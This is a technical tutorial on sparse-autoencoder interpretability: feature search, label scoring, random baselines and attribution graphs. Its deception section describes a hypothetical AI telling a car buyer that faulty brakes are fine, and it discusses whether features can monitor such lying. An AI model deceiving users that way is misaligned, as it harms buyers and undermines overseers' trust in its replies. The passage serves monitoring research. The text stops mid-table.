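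A researcher can find candidate features without labels by comparing matched prompts. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, and ranks features by how much more often they are active on one set. Misleading candidates usually respond to some other difference between the sets. For example, if one set has famous names and the other has invented ones, the invented names may be longer or break into more tokens. Replacing "Yellow Submarine" with "Turquoise Submarine" turns a famous name into an invented one and changes little else.

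A third method ranks features by the words they promote. Each token t in the vocabulary has a vector uₜ in the model's final matrix, and a feature with decoder direction d pushes that token's logit up or down roughly in proportion to

uₜ · d

Listing a feature's top tokens requires only the weights, so it takes seconds and no prompts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng ablated features with such coherent lists and compared each with another feature of similar strength at the same position. Across the layers they tested, the coherent feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs.

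But most features have no such list. By their criteria, only about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 had one, and almost none did in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where features mostly recognise input tokens. This method can also miss features that change where the next layer attends. A search for the words "I apologize" will find features that help produce an apology, but these may be active for many reasons besides an unfamiliar name.

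To rank features by attribution, the researcher computes attribution graphs of the model's behaviour on real prompts and adds up each feature's influence on the output over all paths, including those that pass through other features. Ameisen and colleagues found that this total predicted the effect of ablating a feature much better than the feature's activation or direct contribution did. Lindsey and colleagues averaged the influence over 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently contributed to refusals.

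Many features with high influence are unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, a general arithmetic feature will rank highly on every addition prompt, as will a chat-format feature on every chat. Repeating the ranking on control prompts, such as harmless requests, helps to remove these unrelated features. Attribution also misses features that act only by changing where the model attends.

Finally, a researcher with many labelled examples can fit a probe that may use only a few features. The simplest version tries each feature alone. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, did this with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, using the tags that users had given their posts. They predicted a tag whenever a feature was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and scored the prediction with a version of

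F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that have the tag, and recall is the share of tagged posts that the feature flags. A feature for baseball players might have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 for the tag "baseball". Its F1 is 0.45, a suitably low score for a feature that is too narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the formula so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable.

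They then raised the activation of each selected feature in Gemma 2 9B and had another model judge whether the text moved towards the tag. The selected features did far better than random features with Neuronpedia's automatic labels. They also beat random features when both kept their automatic labels, so the labels alone don't explain the difference.

Like any probe, this one can rely on a shortcut. In posts from a sports forum, for example, a feature for American place names might predict "baseball" quite well. If the probe can combine several features, it may use only one of two near-duplicates, so a feature it leaves out may still matter.

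### Selection inflates the score

Chance matches also inflate the scores of the features that these searches select. Suppose a researcher compares 50 known with 50 unknown names, and that each of 16,384 features is active on a random 10% of names. None of them carries any information. The difference between a feature's activation rates on the two sets has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.06

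The highest of 16,384 such differences will typically be about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.24. The feature with that difference might seem to be active on 22% of unknown names but almost no known ones. Its expected difference on 100 new names is zero. With 500 names of each kind, the highest difference due to chance would be only about 0.08.

Ferrando and colleagues used half of their names to find features, 10% to choose settings and the remaining 40% for testing. This split guards against chance results, but if famous names are shorter than obscure ones throughout the data, a feature that tracks name length could still pass the test. Testing on new kinds of data is more demanding. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on seven forums and one layer of the model, then also tried it on four other forums and a second layer.

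### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model represents that it can recall facts about a given person, place or work. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and prompted Gemma 2 for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can get a fact right by chance or be able to recall facts that the prompts didn't cover.

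For each SAE feature they computed a separation score for unknown names,

s = (share of unknown names where it is active) − (share of known names where it is active)

and reversed the subtraction to look for features of known names. They computed s separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of the four scores. A feature with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 on all four, but it fails on one type of name, so the second feature wins. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens, because such a feature is unlikely to be specific to names.

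The search produced one feature for known names and one for unknown names, and both worked across all four types. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had predicted, the unknown-name feature was active more often on these titles and the known-name feature less often, although some of the titles may have appeared in older text.

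They then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already declined to answer some of them. Raising the feature for unknown names made it decline almost all of them, while raising random features by the same amount had a much smaller effect. Preventing the model from writing along that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

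This is good evidence that the feature affects whether the chat model answers, but weaker evidence about what the feature represents. The names a model can recall facts about are mostly those that appeared often in its training data, so the feature could indicate that a name is unfamiliar rather than that the model lacks the answer.

### Features that known names suppress

Lindsey and colleagues studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing two prompts. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the model apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

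In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards the apology. Features for an unfamiliar name helped activate them, but so did features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. This suggests that the "can't answer" features are active by default and that something has to switch them off before the model answers.

A graph of the Jordan prompt alone could not have shown this, because attribution graphs normally include only active features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature needs a score above 1 to be active, the chat format adds 3 to its score, and a familiar name subtracts 4. For Batkin, the score is 3, so the feature is active. For Jordan, the score is −1, so the activation is zero and the graph has no node for the feature, even though the model answers partly because the familiar name suppressed it.

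Lindsey and colleagues solved this by looking for features active on at least one of the two prompts, which gave them the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt. They then added these features to the Jordan graph and traced what had lowered their scores. Features related to Michael Jordan had activated features for known names and known answers, which in turn lowered the scores of the "can't answer" features. If no suitable second prompt exists, Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive features become active.

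The results of interventions were mostly consistent with this account. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Lowering them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activations, so the circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

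When asked in another prompt for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known name" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and lowering their activity far enough made the model decline to answer. The label "known answer" was therefore too strong for at least some of these features, since they were active when the model recognised the name but did not know the answer.

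Finding a feature that tracks the answer itself requires two sets of prompts that differ in whether the model answers correctly. Ferrando and colleagues ran such a search on the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. They left out refusals and compared activations just before correct and incorrect answers. On the test data, the best feature was more active before a randomly chosen wrong answer than before a randomly chosen correct one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature was most active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so someone searching the labels for "the model is about to make a mistake" would probably have missed it.

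## Mapping where a candidate feature activates

A search usually ends with a candidate feature and a page of texts that seem to fit it, normally the ones that activate it most strongly out of millions of tokens. These strongest examples can be a tiny share of the feature's activations, so it may match the concept on all of them and still be active mostly on other things. Before tracing or changing the feature, a researcher needs to know how often it is active without the concept, and how often the concept occurs without activating it.

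### From the strongest activations to the weakest

Ameisen and colleagues display each feature with the texts that activate it most, along with others spread between its maximum activation and zero. These weaker examples can change how a researcher labels the feature. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, they found a feature that activates on his name but more strongly on the word "synergy". Someone who read only the strongest examples would have called it a synergy feature and dismissed it. Weak examples can also mislead, since they note that small activations often have several unrelated meanings. To cover the range, a researcher can divide it into bands of activation strength and read 50 random examples from each.

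A sample of ordinary text may not include the cases that would reveal a wrong label, so it helps to write some. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using public SAEs and automatic labels for Llama 3.1 8B. A late-layer feature labeled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with "coff". Another feature, whose label described exposure to hazards and influential experiences, activated on a photographer's exposure settings.

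A second coffee feature, from layer 18, did better. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino, and the feature's average and maximum activation both rose with each level. It also activated for coffee in German and Japanese. But it didn't activate on some coffee terms, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto", so even this label is a little too broad.

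### Precision, recall and base rates

For individual tokens, precision is the share of a feature's activations where the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the feature is active. Precision depends on how common the concept is in the text (the base rate).

Suppose a concept is present on 1 token in 10,000, and a feature is active on 80% of those tokens and on 0.05% of all others. In 10 million tokens, the concept occurs 1,000 times, and the feature is active on 800 of them. It is also active on 0.05% of the remaining 9,999,000 tokens, or about 5,000. Its precision is

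800 / (800 + 5,000) ≈ 14%

In general, with recall r, base rate b and false-alarm rate f,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The strongest examples can hide this completely. The table splits the same 5,800 activations by strength, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Strength | Concept present | Concept absent | Precision in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Medium | 400 | 490 | 45% |
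| Weak | 200 | 4,500 | 4% |
| All | 800 | 5,000 | 14% |

The twenty strongest examples all come from the first row, so a researcher would expect at most about one error. Reading equal numbers of examples from each band and averaging the results would give 48%, which is also wrong. Most activations are weak, so the researcher has to weight each band by its number of activations.

The researcher can also raise the threshold for counting the feature as active. Ignoring the weak band raises precision to 55% and lowers recall to 60%. Ignoring the medium band too raises precision to 95% and lowers recall to 20%. If a paper reports precision at one threshold and recall at another, the two figures don't describe the performance of any single detector.

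Test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples cause a related error. If half the tokens had the concept, this feature's precision would be 99.9%. A researcher could correct for that by putting the real base rate into the formula, but would also need an accurate value for the false-alarm rate, f. A test with 1,000 negative tokens would have only about a 39% chance of producing even one false alarm, so it could not distinguish a rate of 0.05% from zero. It is easier to estimate precision by sampling the feature's activations in ordinary text and checking each one.

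Recall is harder to estimate, because the researcher has to find occurrences of the concept without using the feature. If the concept occurs about once every 10,000 tokens, someone who reads 100,000 tokens will find only about ten occurrences. A keyword search finds more but misses occurrences in unusual wording. If the feature misses those too, the recall estimate will be too high. One possible cause of low recall is that narrower features activate on some of the occurrences instead.

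Low precision doesn't necessarily rule a feature out. A feature's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so weak false activations may have little effect. If the 800 correct activations average 5 and the 5,000 false ones average 0.5, the correct ones account for 62% of the total activation. Precision is therefore worth reporting both by count and by activation strength. If most of the total activation comes from false activations, the label is wrong even if the top examples fit it.

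### How automatic labels are written and scored

People can't feasibly read samples for millions of features, so language models write most labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, GPT-4 read five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a label explaining the feature. GPT-3.5 then used only the label to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

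Random fragments are preferable in principle, according to the paper, but the test covered only 640 tokens. If a feature is strongly active on 1 token in 10,000, a random sample of that size has about a 6% chance of containing at least one such token.

Simulation, the original scoring method, predicts every activation. This takes a lot of compute, and researchers have since added scores that need less. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes detection, fuzzing and surprisal. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares detection and fuzzing with simulation and with a score called purity.

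| Score | Task for the judging model | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token from the label | Correlation with the actual activations |
| Detection | Decide which texts activate the feature | How well its answers separate activating from other texts |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a text are the activating ones | How well its answers separate correct from incorrect marks |
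| Purity | Rate how well texts fit the label | Whether the texts that fit have the highest activations |
| Surprisal | Predict the words of a text with and without the label | How much the label helps on activating texts |

Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can reveal what is wrong with it. Suppose a feature is active on "like" only in comparisons, but its label is "the word 'like'". The label will score well on fuzzing, because the marked word in each activating text is "like". It will score worse on detection, because the judge will also pick texts such as "I like tea", where the feature is inactive.

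The choice of activating texts matters at least as much as the choice of score. For example, a perfect judge could be given 50 activating and 50 random texts for the feature with 14% precision, along with a label that names the feature's concept. The judge would classify nearly all the random texts correctly. If the activating texts came from the strong band, it would also classify 95% of those correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 98%. If they were a random sample of all activations, it would classify only 14% of them correctly, and overall accuracy would fall to 57%.

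Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores for individual features depend on the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the model that wrote the label, and the wording of the label. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their main statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score across runs, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run does not predict its score in the next.

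When only the activating texts were redrawn, this share was about zero for simulation and purity in both models. For detection, it was 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus. Rewording the label mattered much less, and the values for simulation were 0.86 and 0.93. Average scores did not reveal how much the choice of texts mattered. The mean detection score in Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten best features by simulation on one general web corpus overlapped with the ten best on another less than chance would predict.

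Some of this instability may come from the small samples, since each corpus supplied only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. But public labels are often based on small samples too. A researcher using a label score as evidence about one feature should resample the texts several times and report how much the score varies.

### Addition, where the map can be complete

For most concepts, a researcher can only sample the relevant texts. Two-digit addition is an exception, because there are only 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid of a against b. Within this set of prompts, the plot completely describes when the feature is active.

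A feature for one of the two numbers appears as a horizontal or vertical stripe, a feature for the approximate size of the sum as a diagonal band, and a feature for final digits as a regular grid of dots. Ameisen and colleagues sorted the features into those that detect a number in the problem, those that detect a property of the sum, and "lookup table" features that respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.

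The plots exposed several mistakes in the feature labels, including "sum ends in 5" for the lookup feature for 6 and 9. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, and 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order. If the feature covers exactly those 200, the wrong label has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Every activating example would then fit the label, and the mistake would show only in sums that end in 5 but don't activate the feature, such as 32 + 43.

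They also struggled to distinguish features for approximate sums at different scales. They could not always tell whether a feature was limited to a few inputs or only appeared limited because those inputs were common in the sample texts. They expect labels to be even worse in less orderly areas, such as the many kinds of refusal.

A short argument explains why the model needs lookup features at all. Before the nonlinear function, a feature's score is a sum of contributions. If it reads only the two numbers, its score is s(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), and therefore

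s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the resulting score is positive. A feature for "sum is 5" must then have positive scores on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two scores have the same total as the scores on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same numbers appear in each position. At least one of the latter scores must therefore be positive, so the feature is also active on a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can detect a sum exactly in one step from the separate numbers, which is a reason to doubt the label "sum is 5" for any feature that reads only the two numbers.

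Ameisen and colleagues then tested their labels on 36 + 59. The graph for this prompt had one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. They suppressed groups of features by setting each activation to the negative of its original value.

| Group they suppressed | Effect on the answer, normally 95 |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
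| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Which path each suppression disrupted is better evidence than the exact digits of the model's answers. Suppressing either final digit shut down the whole final-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, while suppressing the features for approximate size did the opposite. The answer 98 could be explained by the approximate size still pointing to the nineties and the model, with the 6 suppressed, computing the last digit as if it were adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

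The map is complete only for "calc:" prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses the same addition circuitry in very different contexts, which this map can't show. But the method suits any hypothesis that a researcher can test with a small, closed set of prompts. For the angry speaker, the researcher could run all 1,000 combinations of ten emotions, twenty situations and five kinds of text. A feature for anger would appear as a stripe across every situation and kind of text, and a feature for complaints as a stripe across emotions.

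### Cue words and counterexamples

Many studies have looked for features of reasoning by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text. But worked solutions also differ in wording, because they are full of words such as "wait" and "therefore". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features still track reasoning when the words and the reasoning are separated.

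They required a genuine reasoning feature to be active on text that involves reasoning, to ignore phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and to stay active when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then found the words or short phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. To measure the change, they used

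d = (mean activation with cues − mean activation without) / standard deviation

Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became more active. This widely quoted range counts every feature with a d of at least 0.2, a small effect at which two normal distributions still overlap by 92%. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the cues and kept the largest effect for each feature. In the 14 combinations from the three models they studied most closely, between 23% and 66% of features had a d of at least 0.8, the usual standard for a large effect. A few cue words account for much of the activation of those features.

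Next, they examined up to 20 of the remaining features in each of these combinations, 248 in all. Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text without reasoning that imitated the suspected pattern, such as a complaint that begins "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". These texts counted if they activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second kind was a paraphrase of reasoning, which counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each kind. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases.

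This test is very strict, because a feature fails if a capable adversary can find a few exceptions, however rare they are in ordinary text. The better of the two coffee features might fail too, since Gemini could rewrite a passage about coffee using words such as "ristretto". A count of zero therefore refutes the claim that any of these features tracks reasoning in general, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong, which requires precision and recall on natural text. Running the procedure on features whose meaning nobody disputes, to see how many pass, would also be informative.

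Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse dictionaries pick up cues because an L1 penalty removes weak activations. When the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every activation and sets those below λ/2 to zero. Suppose λ/2 is 0.2, and a cue word contributes a strength of 1 along a single direction. The reasoning contributes the same overall magnitude, but spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each. The dictionary then keeps 0.8 of the cue and none of the reasoning. They prove a version of this for an idealised dictionary and a similar result for TopK. It is still unclear whether this explains what real SAEs learn.

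The ICML 2026 version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that shallow cues can explain most of the candidate reasoning features. The paper also accepts that the models may represent reasoning across many features at once.

### Features labelled "deception"

A feature labeled "deception" may activate only on text about deception. A dictionary's training text contains many stories about liars and reports of fraud, and a feature that activates on them could easily get this label. But someone monitoring a model wants to know whether the feature activates when the model itself deceives a user, and a deceptive reply may contain no words connected with deception.

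To find out whether a candidate feature activates when the model is deceiving someone or when deception is the topic, the researcher needs two kinds of conversation. In the first, the model deceives without mentioning deception, for example while helping to sell a used car. In the second, it discusses deception honestly.

| Conversation | Model's reply | Feature for the topic | Feature for the model's own deception |
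|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's notes report faulty brakes | "The brakes are in excellent condition" | Inactive | Active |
| The notes report that a mechanic has replaced the faulty brakes | "The brakes are in excellent condition" | Inactive | Inactive |
| The user asks about a novel whose hero is a con man | An accurate summary | Active | Inactive |

The first two replies are identical, so a difference in the feature's activation between them can't come from their wording. Both sets of notes mention a fault, which makes it less likely that the feature is responding to the mention of one. The researcher should check that the model knows about the fault, for instance by asking in a copy of the conversation whether the brakes are safe. If the model answers incorrectly, the reply may be an honest mistake. The prompt should not tell the model to lie, because a feature for that instruction would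 be active as well.

Deception features may depend on the wording of the text used to find them, as most of the reasoning features did. Both kinds were found using text that displays the behaviour. The reasoning results don't show how many deception features would fail in the same way. Until a feature has passed a test for dependence on wording, its inactivity during a conversation is no evidence that the model is being honest.

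### Random baselines

A label can fit a feature well even when training did little to shape it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions with some parts fixed at random values. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random feature directions throughout training. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The frozen-encoder version fixes the random projection that determines where each feature is active, and training adjusts only each feature's threshold and decoder direction.

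The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The last column is the average accuracy of the best single feature at recognising concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, where guessing would give 50%.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% |
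| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% |

GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each dictionary and predicted which texts would activate them. The labels had an average accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

That comparison is less damaging than it looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and the encoder, which determines where a feature is active, trains freely in this version. The frozen encoder is a better control for a map of activations, and its labels scored much worse, with only about 30% of its features above 0.7. But those features are random projections with a threshold, so even 30% is high enough to make a score of 0.7 weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model represents.

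Rajamanoharan and colleagues had earlier found something similar when they scored labels for a random, untrained SAE. The correlations were much worse than for trained SAEs, but their average was clearly above zero. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of similar size and trained ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of the randomised and trained versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

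The control suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn features for individual words, and such features are easy to label. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there depend more on context. In randomised models it stayed low.

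Trained models have done better than random ones in other comparisons. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Label scores seem to fail to separate the two mainly where single words are enough for a high score.

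For a hypothesis about one representation, how good a match the search would find by chance matters more than the dictionary's average quality. The control that takes the least compute uses random directions and needs no training. The researcher draws as many random directions as the dictionary has features, and sets each threshold so that the direction is active about as often as a typical feature. The researcher then runs the same search on the same prompts, and puts the best random direction through the same test on new text. If the candidate is active on 70% of angry speakers and 5% of calm ones, but the best random direction is active on 60% and 5%, the candidate's results are little evidence of a learned feature for anger.

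If the hypothesis concerns meaning or context, the researcher should also train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model and search it for a matching feature. Any match there must come from the words themselves and a random network's processing of them. A candidate feature for "the speaker is angry" should clearly outperform that match on politely worded anger and cheerful swearing, where the wording is misleading.

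## Tracing what activates the feature and what it affects

Suppose a candidate feature for Texas is active while a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have gone from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Or it may have learned to follow "Dallas" with "Austin" directly, in which case the Texas feature is active but doesn't affect this answer. An activation map looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what activated the feature on this prompt and what the feature affected, and an attribution graph estimates both.

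### Making the model linear on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by swapping every MLP layer for its transcoder. The replacement model can run on its own, but its errors build up from layer to layer. With their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

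A graph of a model that often gives a different answer would explain little. At each layer and position, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed:

e = MLP(x) − TC(x)

Adding these error terms as constants makes the local replacement model reproduce the original model's activations and output exactly, but only on this prompt. The match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder features work the way the model does.

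Two nonlinear operations still separate one feature from the next. An attention head converts its scores for earlier positions into weights that sum to 1, and normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before a layer takes it as input. Both make the effect of one feature depend on everything else in the stream. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both operations by recording the attention weights and divisors from the original run and treating them as fixed numbers. If a head gave "Dallas" a weight of 0.4 in that run, it still multiplies what it copies from that position by 0.4 when the features change.

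As in the first section, the contribution of a source s to a target feature t is its activation times a linear weight:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

For a path that stays at one position, w is the dot product of the source's decoder direction dₛ and the target's encoder row eₜ. In a graph, w also includes every route through the frozen attention heads. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it for per-layer transcoders as

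w(s→t) = dₛᵀ J eₜ

where the matrix J describes how a change in the stream at the source's position arrives at the target's. For a cross-layer feature, the weight sums over all the layers it writes to before the target reads the stream.

Adding up all the contributions, and any constant bias, gives the target's pre-activation, its score before the threshold:

hₜ = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + A(s₃→t) + …

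A single backward pass from a target gives the weights from all earlier nodes, so the software doesn't have to list the routes one by one, and the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. *Circuit-Tracer* starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability, and works backwards. A feature that is active at three positions appears as three nodes.

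### A small graph worked by hand

The numbers below are invented. Three sources contribute to the "Texas" feature on the Dallas prompt.

| Source | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 1.8 | 60% |
| "state" | 0.5 | 17% |
| Error node | 0.7 | 23% |
| Pre-activation of "Texas" | 3.0 | 100% |

Suppose "Texas" in turn supplies 75% of the input to "say Austin", a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Another 15% comes from "capital" and 10% comes directly from "Dallas". The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" then carries 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of the input to "say Austin". With the direct 10%, "Dallas" accounts for 55% in total.

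In a real graph nobody can add up the paths by eye, so Ameisen and colleagues use a matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the target's total, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A holds the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths, and so on, and the sum over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

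where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B measures how much one node influences another over all paths between them, with each path counting as the product of its shares. If the graph has several possible outputs, the influence of a node is an average weighted by their probabilities. The longest path in the toy graph has two steps, so B is just A + A².

| Node | Direct share of "say Austin" | Through "Texas" | Influence |
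|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| "Dallas" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| "capital" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "state" | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The influences sum to 1 if we exclude "Texas", which only passes on what it receives. The error node accounts for 0.175 of this, so the replacement score, the share that traces back to input tokens, is 0.825.

Although "Dallas" has an influence of 0.55, removing it wouldn't necessarily remove 55% of "say Austin", because the effect also depends on the activation threshold of "Texas". Without "Dallas", the pre-activation of "Texas" would fall from 3.0 to 1.2. "Texas" would stay active if its threshold were 1, but a threshold of 2 would switch it off and remove all its downstream effects.

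Influence also has no sign, because the calculation uses absolute values. If another source contributed −1.0 to "Texas", it would lower the pre-activation to 2.0 but still count as 25% of the input. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the basketball features had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Both kinds of edge add to a feature's influence, so a researcher has to check the signs along a path before describing what the path does.

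### Pruning and grouping

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. They then keep the edges that carry about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both percentages by hand to balance detail and readability.

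The table shows the compromise on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors. Before pruning, the toy graph has a completeness of 0.90, since "say Austin" (weight 1) gets none of its input from error nodes and "Texas" (weight 0.75) gets 23%. On the acronym prompt, enlarging the graph from 55 to 137 nodes raises completeness by 0.13, and adding another 99 nodes raises it by only 0.04.

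Pruning is useful for discovering how a model produced an output. But someone testing a particular feature should look for it in the full graph first, because pruning may have removed it if its influence was modest. Pruning also affects how sparse the transcoders should be. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing with researchers from several laboratories that had reproduced the method, report that it works better to train transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the extra ones.

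The remaining nodes often include several features that have the same role. On the acronym prompt from the first section, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for that prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such nodes into a supernode and treat it as one unit. They also found no single feature for saying "during". Each candidate was active on only some of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word.

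A person has to decide which features to group together. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder directions and by their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. A year later, Yang and colleagues still relied on human experts when they traced how Gemma 3 4B answers questions about images. Researchers who can regroup features freely can easily arrive at an explanation that is too tidy. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by settling their labels and groups before they ran any interventions.

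### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate a group of Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital. Both groups feed into features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so both explanations at the start of this section are partly right.

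They then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations.

| Inhibited group | Effect on other groups | New output |
|---|---|---|
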